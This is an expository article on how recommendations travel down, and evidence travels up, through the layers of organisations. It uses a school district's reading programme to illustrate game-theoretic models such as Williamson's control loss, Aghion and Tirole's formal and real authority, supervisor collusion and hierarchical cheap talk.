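# How Recommendations and Evidence Pass Through the Layers of an Organisation

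## Districts, principals and teachers as a chain of decisions

Large organisations rarely leave a decision to one person. In a school system, central office staff study a question and make a recommendation, a principal (the head of a school) turns it into instructions, and a teacher decides what happens in the classroom. Hospitals, firms and government departments have similar chains. People at each layer have some discretion over what they do, and they know things that people at other layers do not. Economists study these chains with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose. Education researchers mostly study them by visiting schools to observe and ask questions. Both want to know how much of what one layer knows and intends reaches the next.

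A hypothetical district with thirty primary schools wants to improve second-grade reading. Its reading director finds four trials of a programme in which pupils practise matching letters to sounds for half an hour a day. On average, pupils in the programme finished the year 0.10 standard deviations (SD) ahead of other pupils. The standard deviation measures how spread out scores are, and a gain of 0.10 SD would move a pupil from the middle of a group of a hundred up about four places. The trials were small, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.20 SD. The director recommends the programme to all thirty schools, with five lessons a week.

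One principal reads the memo in August. He likes the programme but wants to keep Fridays for the library, so he tells his teachers to use it four days a week. A teacher in his school finds that half of her class can already read simple words, so she uses the programme on two mornings and books on the others. What the lowest layer does with a recommendation in practice is called its enactment, which here is her two mornings a week.

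### Recommendations down, reports up

The memo and the principal's instructions are recommendations passed down the organisation. The people below can follow, adapt or ignore them, with varying consequences. In May, information starts to flow back up. Pupils sit a test, and the principal rates the teacher after watching two of her lessons. He also returns a form to the district on which he has accurately ticked "programme in use". The director receives thirty ticked forms and thirty average scores, which she must use to decide whether to renew the programme.

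If scores in this school have not changed, she could easily conclude from the forms that five lessons a week achieve nothing, when the pupils had only two. The evidence she receives is misleading because the recommendation was altered as it was passed down.

Herbert Simon, the American social scientist who helped found the modern study of organisations, considered both flows. According to *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019), he named five mechanisms by which an organisation influences its members: the division of tasks, standard practices, the transmission of decisions downwards, channels of communication in all directions, and training. A principal has more at stake in the reports he sends up than in the memos he passes down, because the reports help his superiors to judge him. They can also affect how much he may decide the next year. Some districts grant school leaders more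 or less autonomy depending on their pupils' achievement scores, according to *Viewing Educational Decision Making through an Organizational Lens*, from the National Center for Research in Policy and Practice.

The same work draws on earlier research for the idea that decisions in schools "accrete". Even a choice that a teacher seems to make alone depends on earlier choices by her team, her principal and the central office. A real system has many such lines of influence, including coaches, grade-level teams and informal friendships between offices and schools, so a chain of three people is a simplification. But it keeps the feature that matters most here, a middle layer that receives from one side and passes on to the other.

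Which layer counts as the middle depends on which layers are being considered. In *Unlocking the Potential of Middle-Tier Education Governance for Scaling Impact*, Olsen, Curtiss Wyss and colleagues (2025) place it between the national ministry and the schools, which puts the district in the middle. They describe its job as helping to turn policy into something the people below can carry out and telling the people above about the difficulties, a description that would fit a principal just as well.

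### Why a message changes on the way

A message can change because the person who handles it has different aims, has different knowledge, or understands it differently. The principal cut five lessons to four because he had an aim the director did not share, and the teacher cut four to two because she knew something neither of them did. A colleague in the next room may have changed the programme most, though she believes she is doing exactly what the memo asked. She took "practice in letters and sounds" to mean the worksheets she has used for ten years.

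These causes call for different remedies. Closer checking might make the principal comply, but it would force the teacher to drill children in what they can already do. It would do little for the colleague, who would think she was following the programme until somebody explained it to her. All three cases look alike to the district office because in each there are fewer than five proper lessons.

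Organisation theorists have usually divided the causes of altered messages into two groups. Huber (1986), in *A Study of Organizational Information Search, Acquisition, Storage and Retrieval*, a report for the US Army, distinguishes summarising a message, which shortens it and keeps its meaning, from modifying it, which alters the meaning. Modification need not be dishonest, since correcting a small error in somebody's memo counts too. In a chapter written with Richard Daft, he attributes modification to motives on one side and to perception and limited attention on the other, but concedes that the two are hard to separate because what people want affects what they see. The best-known claim about motives comes from the economist Anthony Downs, who interviewed administrators in the 1960s and concluded that officials reporting upwards exaggerate data favourable to themselves and play down the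 rest. Game theorists add a third cause, that the person in the middle may have good information of her own.

Huber and Daft also retell a story from the Vietnam War, in which a reporter saw American soldiers burn down a hamlet in 1967. The division had ordered the brigade never to burn hamlets. The brigade told the battalion not to burn any unless it was absolutely convinced that the enemy was inside. The battalion told the company to burn the hamlet if it thought any enemy were there, and the company commander ordered his men to burn it. The story shows how three fairly small changes can reverse an order, but not why the officers made them. They may have wanted a freer hand than the division allowed, known more about the hamlet, or heard in each order what they expected to hear. The wording is consistent with all of these explanations.

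Fulk and Mani, who write about subordinates and their superiors, say that when a message changes on its way up, the consequences include managers issuing mistaken directives and failing to issue ones they should.

### How "a modest effect, uncertain" becomes "it works"

Some loss is unavoidable because attention is scarce. The Nautilus Institute's *Gatekeepers, Intermediaries, and the Attention Deficit* quotes Downs's point that the longer messages are, the fewer people an official can effectively hear from. If thirty principals each sent the director ten pages a month, she would have three hundred pages to read. People therefore condense what they pass on, and the losses compound. If three layers in a row each keep half of what they receive, an eighth of the original arrives.

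People passing evidence along often drop the doubt first. James March and Herbert Simon called this uncertainty absorption in their 1958 book *Organizations*. Somebody studies the material, reaches a conclusion and passes on only that, so other people receive "the inferences, instead of the evidence itself" (quoted in Hansen and Borch, 2021, *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine-learning-driven finance*). In March and Simon's example, somebody turns a pile of completed questionnaires into statistical tables, and people further along see only the tables.

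Trials of the reading programme give an average gain of 0.10 SD, with a plausible range from zero to 0.20. The director, who has one page, might write that "trials find a modest gain, though results are uncertain". The principal might then describe it in a note to staff as "a programme backed by research", and a teacher might tell a parent that "it works". Each version is a fair summary of the one before, but the teacher's would apply equally well to a programme with a gain of 0.40 in twenty large trials.

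March and Simon pointed out that the recipient can hardly judge whether a message is correct once the evidence has been removed from it. She has to trust the editing, and any interpretation must rest on her confidence in the source and what she knows of its biases. Evidence is also lost on the way up. The principal saw only two lessons all year and was unsure about one of them, but the rating that reaches the district is "effective".

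Uncertainty absorption can come from any of the three causes. A principal may leave out the doubts about a programme because he wants his staff to get on with it, because he has seen it succeed at another school, or because the word "uncertain" meant little to him.

### The vocabulary of the models

Game theorists use the term "private information" for what one layer knows and the others do not. The director has private information about the trials, and the teacher about her pupils.

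Bias here means only the gap between the actions two people would want if they had the same facts. Suppose the director spent a month in the classroom and learned everything the teacher knows. If she still wanted five lessons and the teacher still wanted two, the whole gap of three lessons would be bias. If she came down to three, two lessons of the original gap would have come from a difference in information and one from bias. Real schools don't run this test, so differences in information are easy to confuse with bias.

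Updating means revising a belief by an amount that depends on the strength of the evidence. Suppose the teacher's own experience suggests that programmes of this sort add nothing, give or take 0.10 SD, while trials suggest they add 0.10, give or take 0.05. The standard rule weights each source by one over the square of its uncertainty, so the trials get four times the weight of her experience and her estimate moves to 0.08. If the trials' uncertainty were 0.20 instead, her estimate would move only to 0.02. If she hears only that the programme works, she cannot tell these cases apart, because she does not know how uncertain the trial result is.

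Reports work the same way for the director. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the programme helps in a particular school. If scores rise in seven out of ten schools where it helps and in four out of ten where it does not, a rise in this school's scores should increase her estimate to about 64 per cent (7/11). A ticked form should not change her estimate if every principal ticks it whatever happens.

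That last case can be a stable equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. If the director ignores the forms, a principal gains nothing by filling them in carefully, and if principals always tick "yes", the director gains nothing by reading them. Both might prefer honest forms and attentive reading, but neither can bring that about alone.

When people move in turn, theorists often find the equilibrium by backward induction, working out the last mover's choice first and then each earlier one. In the reading programme, suppose everyone has the same facts and the director still wants five lessons, the principal four and the teacher two. Each loses the square of the gap between the number of lessons taught and the number they want, so a gap of two is a loss of 4 and a gap of three is a loss of 9. The principal can enforce his instruction by visiting classrooms,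 but the time this takes is a loss of 5 to him. If the teacher disobeys when he visits, she gets a poor rating and loses 6.

The teacher moves last. She teaches two lessons if the principal doesn't visit and the four he asks for if he does, because she loses 4 by obeying and would lose 6 from the poor rating. The principal, who moves before her, loses 5 if he visits and gets the four lessons he wants, but only 4 if he stays in his office and gets two lessons fewer. He therefore stays in his office. The director recommends five lessons and gets two, which she could have worked out before she wrote the memo.

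She might then pay for an assistant to take over half of the visits, which cuts the principal's cost to 2.5. Visits now take place, and the teacher teaches four lessons, not five, because the principal writes the instruction and wants four. A more loyal principal would not get five either, because a teacher told to teach five would lose 9 by obeying and only 6 by accepting the poor rating.

Soviet mathematicians around Moiseev studied problems of this kind as "hierarchical games", in which the party at the top announces its choice first. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), they looked for the best result this party can guarantee itself and studied how that result depends on what it knows about its subordinates' choices. Economists call the party at the top "the principal", whatever its job, so in their terms a school principal is the director's agent.

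The arithmetic above depends on the director knowing every number in it. If the teacher's costs or her pupils' needs are private information, the director has to rely on beliefs about them, and reports start to affect what she does next.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A model shows what follows if people have certain aims and knowledge. The example shows that checking can fail even when the principal mostly agrees with the director, which is not obvious beforehand. It cannot show that any actual principal considers a classroom visit worse than two missing lessons.

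In a laboratory experiment, researchers assign each participant's aims and information and can compare the message sent with the message received, so no other setting separates the three causes as cleanly. But the participants usually play for small sums over an hour or so, with no career at stake and no class of second-graders to teach.

In field experiments, researchers choose at random which working schools receive a programme, so that a later difference in scores comes from the programme and not from the kind of school that volunteers for it. This tests the whole chain at once, which is useful for deciding whether to buy the programme. If scores do not change, however, the programme may be weak, the principals may have diluted it, or the teachers may have dropped it. To find out which, researchers have to observe lessons as well, or apply the treatment at one layer only, for instance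 by training only principals.

Official records cover thousands of schools over many years, but they contain only what people wrote down. To find out whether people believed what they wrote, a researcher needs a second source, such as a principal's confidential rating of a teacher to compare with the official one. The researcher can then measure the gap between the two, but can only infer the reason for it.

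Interviews and observation come closest to revealing people's reasons, and most studies of how school staff interpret policy rely on them. Olsen and colleagues interviewed 90 people in El Salvador, the Kyrgyz Republic, Malawi and Nepal and promised not to attribute quotations. They spoke to officials at both the central and the middle level, so readers can compare the two layers' accounts. They chose interviewees partly for convenience and worked in only two or three regions of each country, and they warn that their findings do not describe every location. Even with a larger sample, interviewees could sincerely misreport what they do. The colleague with the worksheets would tell an interviewer that she is using the programme, and only someone watching her teach would see that she is not.

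## Theory: orders, discretion and supervision across several layers

### Losses that multiply

In the earliest mathematical models of layered organisations, the people below the top have no aims of their own and lose part of whatever reaches them. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used this idea to explain why firms do not grow without limit. He assumed that each layer carries out a fixed fraction of what the layer above intends. With six layers and a fraction of 0.9, an instruction goes down five steps and about 0.59 of the original intention survives. In the reading programme, the principal kept four of the director's five lessons and the teacher kept two of those four, so the fractions were 0.8 and 0.5, and two-fifths of the recommendation reached the pupils.

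A manager can oversee only so many people, so the owner of a growing firm has to add layers. In a simple example, each manager oversees ten people, a worker's output would sell for 2 if the owner's plans arrived intact, workers earn 1, and pay doubles at each step up. If each layer carries out 90% of its instructions, a firm with five layers has 10,000 workers, a wage bill of 12,496 and sales of 13,122, which leaves a profit of 626. Adding a sixth layer increases the workforce to 100,000 but produces a loss of 6,894. If each layer carried out 95% of its instructions, the owner would do best with ten layers and a billion workers.

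The answer depends heavily on a number that Williamson took as given. His reasons for thinking it was below one included psychological experiments in which people passed a story or a drawing along a line. Each person was content with their own version, but the original gradually disappeared. The model does not explain this loss, however, as Mookherjee (2009) points out in *Incentives in Hierarchies*.

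Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's book *Implementation* (1973) is about a federal programme to create jobs in Oakland, California, which needed about seventy separate agreements. They estimated the chance of getting all seventy by multiplying the probabilities of each. If each agreement has a 95 per cent chance and the chances are independent, the result is 0.95 to the power of 70, or about 3 per cent. Even at 99 per cent each, it is slightly under a half. On this arithmetic, it is hard to explain how any federal programme gets going.

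Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that approvals affect one another and that an official who is refused can ask again. If every refusal allows one more try at the same 95 per cent, only one approval in 400 fails for good, and the chance of getting all seventy rises from 3 per cent to 84. Officials can also bundle approvals. Ten packages with a 95 per cent chance each would give 60 per cent overall. Early agreements may start a bandwagon that makes later ones easier to get. Bowen also suggested cutting the policy down, which improves the odds but requires the programme's designers to give up some of what they wanted, the kind of loss Williamson was measuring.

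Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for the model's probabilities and concluded that it fits only one special case of implementation. The model is a poor fit for a district recommendation, for example, because thirty principals decide separately, and if three refuse, the other twenty-seven schools still have the programme.

Both of these models cover only the way down. Zino, Ye and Anderson (2026), in *Assessing performance tradeoffs in hierarchical organizations using a diffusive coupling model*, also cover the way up, again without any strategy. Their organisation is a network of small units in which everybody's position drifts towards the positions of the people they are in contact with. Two numbers set how much weight people give to contacts in the layer above and in the layer below. In simulations with two layers and sixteen people, more weight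 on the layer above brought everybody into agreement faster. The researchers then gave a piece of news to one person at the bottom and timed how quickly it spread. More weight on the layer above sped up the news to a point, then slowed it down. A director whose schools fall into line quickly could be slow to hear that the programme doesn't suit half the classes.

None of this explains why a principal would keep four lessons out of five. An explanation has to take into account the aims of the people in the middle and at the bottom of the organisation.

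### Orders that cost something to disobey

*Solving Structured Hierarchical Games Using Differential Backward Induction* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a general form for such games. One player at the top moves first, and the players in each layer below choose after seeing the move of the layer above. Each player's gain depends on their own choice, their immediate superior's choice, and the choices of everyone in the lowest layer. The solution is a set of plans in which each player's choice remains the best one after any earlier move, and one can in principle find it by backward induction.

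Three players make a game small enough to solve by hand. The director recommends r hours of the reading programme a week. The principal would prefer xP hours, and he instructs his teacher to give p hours. He picks p to minimise

(p − xP)² + c(p − r)²

The teacher would prefer xT hours and actually teaches a hours. She picks a to minimise

(a − xT)² + c(a − p)²

The first term in each line is the discomfort of departing from one's own preference. The second is the penalty for departing from one's superior, which might be an awkward meeting or a poor rating, and c sets its weight.

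The teacher moves last, so the solution starts with her choice. The sum is smallest where its slope is zero, at a = (xT + c·p) / (1 + c), a weighted average of her own preference and her instructions. The principal's choice has the same form, p = (xP + c·r) / (1 + c). Suppose c is 2 and neither of them wants the programme, so that xP and xT are both zero. The principal passes on two-thirds of r, the teacher carries out two-thirds of that, and four-ninths of the recommendation reaches the classroom. A director who wants one hour a week therefore has to ask for 2.25 hours. The principal will then ask for an hour and a half, and the teacher will give an hour.

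This is one possible source of Williamson's fraction, which here is c / (1 + c). For the fraction to be 0.9, the cost of disobeying has to weigh nine times as much as a person's own wishes. In this game nothing is lost if all three people want the same number of hours, however many layers there are between them, whereas in Williamson's firm the loss happens whatever people want.

When c is 2, the hours taught equal four-ninths of the recommendation, plus two-ninths of the hours the principal wants, plus three-ninths of the hours the teacher wants. The principal has the least influence of the three because his wishes, like the director's, have to pass through the teacher, but he doesn't write the recommendation.

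Asking for more than she wants is risky, though. If the principal and teacher in another school both want exactly one hour, a recommendation of 2.25 hours raises the teaching time to about an hour and thirty-three minutes. The director sends one memo to thirty schools, so to inflate the recommendation correctly she would need to know what people in each school want and how much they mind disobeying her. They are unlikely to tell her if they know how she will use the information.

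The four-ninths also depends on the assumption that the principal cares only about the instruction he gives, not about what the teacher does with it. Suppose instead that he cares about the hours taught, so that his first term is (a − xP)². If he and the teacher both want no programme, he now passes on nine-elevenths of the recommendation, because he can leave some of the resistance to her. Six-elevenths reaches the classroom, up from four-ninths.

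A principal who agrees with the director may exaggerate the director's memo to bring the teacher closer to what they both want. Suppose the director recommends one hour, the principal also wants one hour, and the teacher wants none. If the principal cares only about what his instruction says, he asks for an hour and gets forty minutes. If he cares about what happens in the classroom, he asks for about sixty-five minutes and gets forty-four. Which of these he cares about probably depends on how his superiors judge him. Ticked forms would encourage him to focus on the instruction, while classroom visits from the district office would encourage him to focus on the teaching.

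Jia, Mate and colleagues (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Hierarchical Epidemic Control*, analyse a larger game in which the upper layers do care about what happens at the bottom. A national government announces how much social activity to allow in an epidemic, states respond, and counties respond to their states. Each state and county weighs infections, the cost of restrictions, and a squared penalty for departing from the policy of the level directly above it. The paper lists education, such as the choice of topics for primary schools, among the areas with a similar structure.

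The researchers simulated two states with five counties each. In one state 10 per cent of people were already infected, and in the other 70 to 90 per cent. They scored every outcome by the government's own costs, so letting the government choose a separate policy for each county was bound to score best. In the fairer comparison, with a single national policy, letting the lower levels choose generally did no better, and often did worse where the penalty for departing from the national policy was low.

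The exception arose when the government put a weight between 0.80 and 0.95 on infections and the rest on the cost of restrictions. In that range the best policy could differ between counties, and in some simulations the counties' own choices came closer to it than a single rule did. In a version with 83 real counties in New York and New Jersey, the exception again appeared only in a narrow range of high weights.

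Jia and colleagues also found free-riding. When the penalty for disobedience was close to zero, the heavily infected state kept its restrictions loose while its neighbour bore the burden of strict ones. In many of the simulations, a small penalty removed most of the difference. This is a reasonable argument for some central control where one unit's choice affects another. It applies only partly to schools. A teacher who skips phonics does little harm to the school across town, though she may leave a problem for next year's teacher.

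A bigger difference is that the government in this game knows every county's infection rate and preferences, whereas the teacher in the reading programme cut her lessons because she knew something about her pupils that the director didn't. Such private information is the best reason for discretion, and the simulations leave it out, so they are weak evidence against letting teachers decide.

### Formal and real authority

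Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole started from the opposite situation, in which nobody knows the right answer until somebody works to find it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision. A school principal may have the right to choose the reading books, but if only the teacher has read them, he will usually approve the ones she proposes, and she has the real authority.

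In the model, a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects, some so bad that neither would pick a project without knowing what it was worth. The superior puts in effort E, between zero and one, which is also his chance of finding out what each project is worth. The subordinate's effort e is likewise her chance of finding out. His favourite project is worth B to him and βb to her, and hers is worth b to her and αB to him. The fractions α and β measure how far their interests agree.

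Suppose he has the right to decide. If he finds out what the projects are worth, he picks his favourite. If only she finds out, she proposes her favourite, and he accepts because it is better for him than no project. If neither finds out, no project goes ahead. Each of them increases effort until its marginal cost equals its marginal benefit, which is (1 − E)b for her and (1 − αe)B for him.

Close oversight weakens a subordinate's initiative because her work matters only when her superior has not found the answer himself, which happens with probability 1 − E. The more he looks into things, the more often he overrules her after she has done the work, so she does less of it. This happens even if he is neither hostile nor mistaken, as long as he is well informed and prefers something slightly different.

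If he gives her the right to decide, her condition becomes (1 − βE)b and his becomes (1 − e)B. She then has more reason to investigate at any given level of his effort, because he can no longer overrule her, and he has less reason to investigate.

This example shows when he should hand over the right to decide. Let B and b both be 1, let the cost of effort be its square, and let both fractions be a half. If he keeps the right, he finds the answer 43 per cent of the time and she finds it 29 per cent of the time. If he hands it over, the two figures swap. After the cost of his effort, he gains 0.33 by keeping the right and 0.30 by handing it over, so he keeps it. But if her favourite project is worth nine-tenths as much to him as his own, he gains 0.42 by keeping the right and 0.47 by handing it over. Handing it over becomes better for him once her favourite is worth more than about 63 per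 cent as much to him as his own.

A promise not to interfere is a poor substitute, because the principal has every reason to break it once he knows which project he prefers, and the teacher can foresee this. Aghion and Tirole therefore suggested that a superior might gain from having more subordinates than he can properly oversee. A principal with forty teachers cannot look into every choice of book. The teachers know this, so they have more reason to read the books themselves.

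This changes the effect of a high c, the cost of disobedience. In the earlier game, raising c always brought the classroom closer to the recommendation. Here, a principal who supervises closely may get more obedience, but the teacher may never make the effort to discover that half her class can already read simple words. How much he loses depends on how much she could have learned. If the lesson is fully scripted and the pupils all need the same thing, he may lose very little.

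The only effort in the model is effort to learn which project is best, and in the basic version the subordinate earns a fixed wage, which fits teachers on a salary scale fairly well. Other economists have run laboratory experiments to test whether people respond to losing authority as these conditions imply.

### Supervisors who need watching

The superiors so far have named a number or kept a right. They can also announce in advance a rule for how they will respond to each choice a subordinate might make. The Soviet mathematician Yuri Germeier published a theorem about such games in 1971, according to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, and economists arrived at the same setting independently in their work on taxes and insurance. Performance pay is one such rule. It works only if somebody can see the performance, which is one reason organisations have supervisors.

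Supervisors can be idle too, so somebody has to supervise them. Williamson assumed, as seems natural, that control weakens a little at each step. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz tested this assumption in a 1978 model, which Mookherjee describes in his survey. In the model, supervisors divide their time among their subordinates. Nobody knows in advance whether a check is coming, but with some probability a supervisor learns how much of the week a subordinate really worked, and the firm then withholds pay for the rest.

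Calvo and Wellisz found that this arrangement does not limit the size of the firm, because adding layers does not by itself cause a loss of control. Suppose an owner can profitably oversee ten workers at a certain wage. She can instead hire ten supervisors on the same terms and have each of them oversee ten workers on those terms. A supervisor earns the same wage and is as likely to be caught shirking as a worker in the small firm, so he works just as hard, and the owner can repeat the arrangement for as many layers as she likes.

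The conclusion changes if people know when somebody will check them. They then work only while somebody is watching, and every hour of work at the bottom needs an hour of supervision from each layer above, so the owner's hours limit the organisation's size. In schools, this would make a classroom visit with a week's notice much less useful than an unannounced one. Yingyi Qian's 1994 model also produces a limit, but by assuming that a manager's slackness reduces output directly. Mookherjee objects that Qian doesn't explain why it should.

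Calvo and Wellisz also assumed that supervisors report honestly. Tirole dropped this assumption in 1986. In his model, a worker knows whether her job is easy or hard this year, but her employer sees only the results. In an easy year, she could work less, produce the results of a hard year and claim the job was hard. To get full effort in easy years, the employer has to pay her enough extra, say $400, that pretending is not worthwhile.

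The employer can hire a supervisor, who sometimes finds proof of which kind of year it is. The supervisor cannot forge proof, but he can hide it. If he honestly reports proof that the job was easy, the employer saves the $400. But on a fixed salary he gains nothing by reporting it, and the worker would pay him up to $400 to hide it. So the employer has to offer the supervisor at least as much to reveal the proof as the worker would offer him to hide it.

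That need not cost the employer anything. If proof of an easy year turns up one year in four, a $400 reward is worth $100 a year on average, and a supervisor who doesn't mind uncertainty will accept a salary $100 lower. A supervisor who dislikes uncertain pay will not accept the full cut, and the employer has to pay the difference. The employer can reduce this cost by lowering the worker's extra pay, which gives the worker and supervisor less to gain from hiding the proof, but then the worker puts in less effort. If the supervisor will accept no risk at all, the employer has to remove the extra pay completely.

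Even this last supervisor is worth hiring if his pay is low enough. He will gladly produce proof that the job was hard, because that helps the worker and does him no harm. A principal of this kind would send the district good evidence that a class was difficult but none that a teacher had made little effort. His reports would all be true, but they would mislead the director unless she allowed for the missing ones.

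Secret deals in schools need not involve money. A principal who keeps quiet may get a cooperative teacher, help with the school play, or a year without a formal complaint. Tirole assumed that such deals hold without friction, and most later theorists have done the same. The usual defence is that people who work together for years can trust each other. Mookherjee calls this handwaving, though the defence is more plausible for a principal and a teacher in one building than for an auditor who visits once. Official teacher ratings that are more favourable than principals' private opinions would fit the theory, but they would also fit a dislike of quarrels.

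The theory predicts that if the district raises the teacher's bonus for a good rating from $400 to $2,000, it will have to pay the principal five times as much for an honest report. A district that attaches large bonuses to ratings and pays its principals a flat salary should therefore expect generous ratings. One remedy, which Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée proposed in 1993, is to have outside auditors check the reports of inside ones.

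### Dealing with teachers through their principals

A director could set terms with every teacher herself, or set terms with the principals and let them deal with the teachers. If communication takes no time or effort, the director can commit to her own rules, and nobody makes side deals, then she can do at least as well alone as through any chain of managers. She would collect everybody's information, under rules that make honesty worthwhile, and issue instructions. Economists call this the revelation principle. Managers can't improve on direct control under these conditions, so the useful question is when working through them does equally well.

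Suppose a job is worth $1,000 to the employer. The worker's cost of doing it is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1,000, and only she knows it. An employer who deals with her directly does best by offering $500. She accepts half the time, and the employer gains $250 on average.

Now a contractor stands between them, and he doesn't know the worker's cost either. Whatever the employer offers him for the finished job, he does best to offer the worker half and keep the rest if the worker accepts. The employer's best offer is still $500, so the worker is offered $250 and accepts only a quarter of the time. The employer's average gain falls to $125. Because the employer and the contractor each hold back a margin, some jobs worth doing go undone.

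The employer can avoid this by charging the contractor $250 in advance and promising him the full $1,000 if the job gets done. His best offer to the worker is then $500, the same as the employer would have offered. On average he gets his $250 back, and the employer is as well off as if she had dealt with the worker directly. This works only if the contractor signs before he learns anything about the worker's cost and is willing to lose $250 half the time.

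Nahum Melumad, Mookherjee and Stefan Reichelstein proved a more general result in 1995, for a manager who does part of the work himself and has private costs of his own. Dealing through him does as well as dealing with everybody directly under three conditions:

- He agrees terms with the top before he talks to the people below him.
- The top can see the final result, and can also see either what he pays the people below or how much of the work he does himself.
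- He doesn't mind risk and can bear a loss.

In this case the top pays the division manager a share of his division's profit, after the payments he makes to his subordinates, rather than selling him the whole job. The share is below one, which in effect subsidises the work he passes down, because he would otherwise pass down too little.

A manager who knows his subordinates well can be less useful to top management than one might expect. Suppose the contractor knows the worker's cost exactly. He accepts the employer's $500 whenever the cost is below it, pays the worker her cost, and keeps the difference. The employer gains $250 on average, the same as without him, so only the contractor profits from his knowledge.

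With two workers, the answer depends on how their work fits together. If one worker's effort makes the other's more valuable, as good teaching in first grade may do for second grade, the top can do better through an informed manager than by dealing with each worker separately. When one worker's costs are low, the other is given more work, and the manager takes both into account when he reports. If the workers are near substitutes, like two tutors who could fill the same post, the manager removes the competition between them and the top pays more. Mookherjee gives these results for particular patterns of costs, and they can change when the workers differ a lot.

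What the top can see also matters in longer chains. Hubert (2020), in *Continuous-time incentives in hierarchies*, studies a firm whose owner sees only the net result of everybody's work. The workers affect only the average level of their own results, but the manager's contracts with them also affect how much the net result fluctuates over time. The owner's best contract therefore depends on both the level and the fluctuations. A director who looks only at a school's average score at the end of the year has much less information than Hubert's owner.

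Mookherjee thinks the conditions for costless delegation suit governments that buy from large corporations, as in defence or health care, but doubts that they describe salaried managers. Even where the conditions hold, side deals can undermine delegation, because a manager can overstate what he paid a subordinate and privately take some of it back. A school principal meets almost none of the conditions. He has usually known his teachers for years before the director's memo arrives. He lives on a salary and could not pay the district for a bad year. The district can see his school's scores but has no record of what he gave his teachers for their cooperation, perhaps a better classroom or a free period on Fridays.

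## Theory: unverifiable messages passed through a biased middle layer

### Why a biased adviser speaks in grades

The director has read the trials of the reading programme, but the teachers have not. They cannot check her summary, which takes her no effort to write and commits her to nothing. Economists call such messages cheap talk. A teacher who knows that the director is keen on the programme has good reason to discount what she writes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much information such messages can still convey.

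Suppose the right share of the daily reading hour to spend on the programme is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the director knows it. The teacher chooses the share her class spends, and her loss is the square of the gap between her choice and the right share. The director wants the class to spend slightly more than the right share, perhaps because the school board likes to see the programme in use. The extra is her bias, b. If b is 0.02, she wants about one minute more than is best for the pupils.

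If the teacher took the director at her word, the director would write 0.52 when she knew that the right share was 0.50. A teacher who expected this would subtract 0.02, so the director would write 0.54, and so on. The teacher therefore cannot believe any exact figure, but can believe a coarse grade, because exaggerating by a whole grade would move the teacher much further than the director wants.

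Suppose she uses two grades, "a little" when the right share is below a cut-off t and "a lot" when it is above. A teacher who hears "a little" does best to choose the middle of that range, t/2, and a teacher who hears "a lot" chooses (1 + t)/2. The director is most tempted to misreport when the right share is close to t. When it is exactly t, she wants t + b, and she must like the teacher's two possible choices equally, so t + b has to lie halfway between them:

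t + b = (1 + 2t)/4, which gives t = 1/2 − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3 and the teacher chooses 0.15 or 0.65. If the right share is 0.2, the director wants 0.3. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she truthfully writes "a little". Once the bias reaches 0.25, the cut-off falls to zero and she can't say anything credible.

With more than two grades, the same condition must hold at every cut-off, which makes each grade 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest grade has width w, the widths of N grades add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b. The grades must fill the range from 0 to 1, so w is positive only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired a fault in the original proof that such equilibria exist and confirmed the theorem.

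For a director with a bias of 0.02, the left side is 0.8 with five grades and 1.2 with six, so she can use at most five. The grades' widths are 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36, and the teacher responds with 0.02, 0.10, 0.26, 0.50 or 0.82 of the hour. The low grades are narrow because a keen director is believable when she recommends very little. Compared with no message, the grades reduce the teacher's expected loss from 0.083 to 0.0065 and her typical error from about seventeen minutes to about five.

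This is the best case, but careless memos that nobody reads are also an equilibrium, like the ticked forms. With squared losses, the director's expected loss is the teacher's plus b², so both agree on which equilibrium is best (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, 2024). Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, give reasons to expect the most informative equilibrium, partly by showing that people who keep adjusting to each other's behaviour reach it. Their result requires that higher messages never signal lower values, and the model still allows for a staff room that has stopped reading the district's memos.

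### A principal in between

In *Hierarchical cheap talk*, Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013) studied what happens when a message has to pass through other people who also have a stake in the decision. They began with pure strategies, in which each person always responds to the same message in the same way.

Suppose the principal's bias is 0.1, so he wants six minutes more than the right amount. He receives the director's second-lowest grade, so he expects the right share to be about 0.10 and would like the teacher to spend 0.20. If he reports the grade truthfully, she will spend 0.10. If he reports the next grade up, she will spend 0.26, which is closer to what he wants. He therefore exaggerates, the teacher learns not to believe him, and the five-grade system breaks down.

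A principal passes a grade on only if half the gap between neighbouring choices is at least as large as his bias. With five grades, the smallest gap is 0.08, and half of that, 0.04, is too small. With four, the teacher's lowest two choices are 0.065 and 0.235, and half the gap between them is 0.085, which is still too small. With three, she chooses 0.13, 0.42 or 0.79. Half the smallest gap is then 0.147, which is large enough for the principal to pass on what he hears, but the teacher's expected loss rises to 0.0103.

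| Principal's bias | Grades that reach the teacher | Teacher's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.04 | five | 0.0065 |
| up to 0.085 | four | 0.0072 |
| up to about 0.147 | three | 0.0103 |
| up to 0.25 | two | 0.0212 |
| above 0.25 | no usable message | 0.0833 |

A principal five times as biased as the director makes the teacher only about one minute less accurate, because most of the distinctions lost are fine ones at the bottom of the scale. The principal's expected loss is the teacher's plus the square of his own bias, so he too would be better off if all five grades got through. He can't achieve this by promising to pass grades on faithfully, because he would break the promise whenever he received a low grade.

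In these equilibria, everyone in the middle must be willing to pass on every grade, so their order makes no difference. If an area superintendent with a bias of 0.05 joins the chain, three grades still reach the teacher, whether the superintendent comes before or after the principal. Ten principals in a row, each with a bias of 0.1, would do no more harm than one. Only the most biased person in the middle matters, whereas in Williamson's model of the firm each added layer lost a further fraction of the message.

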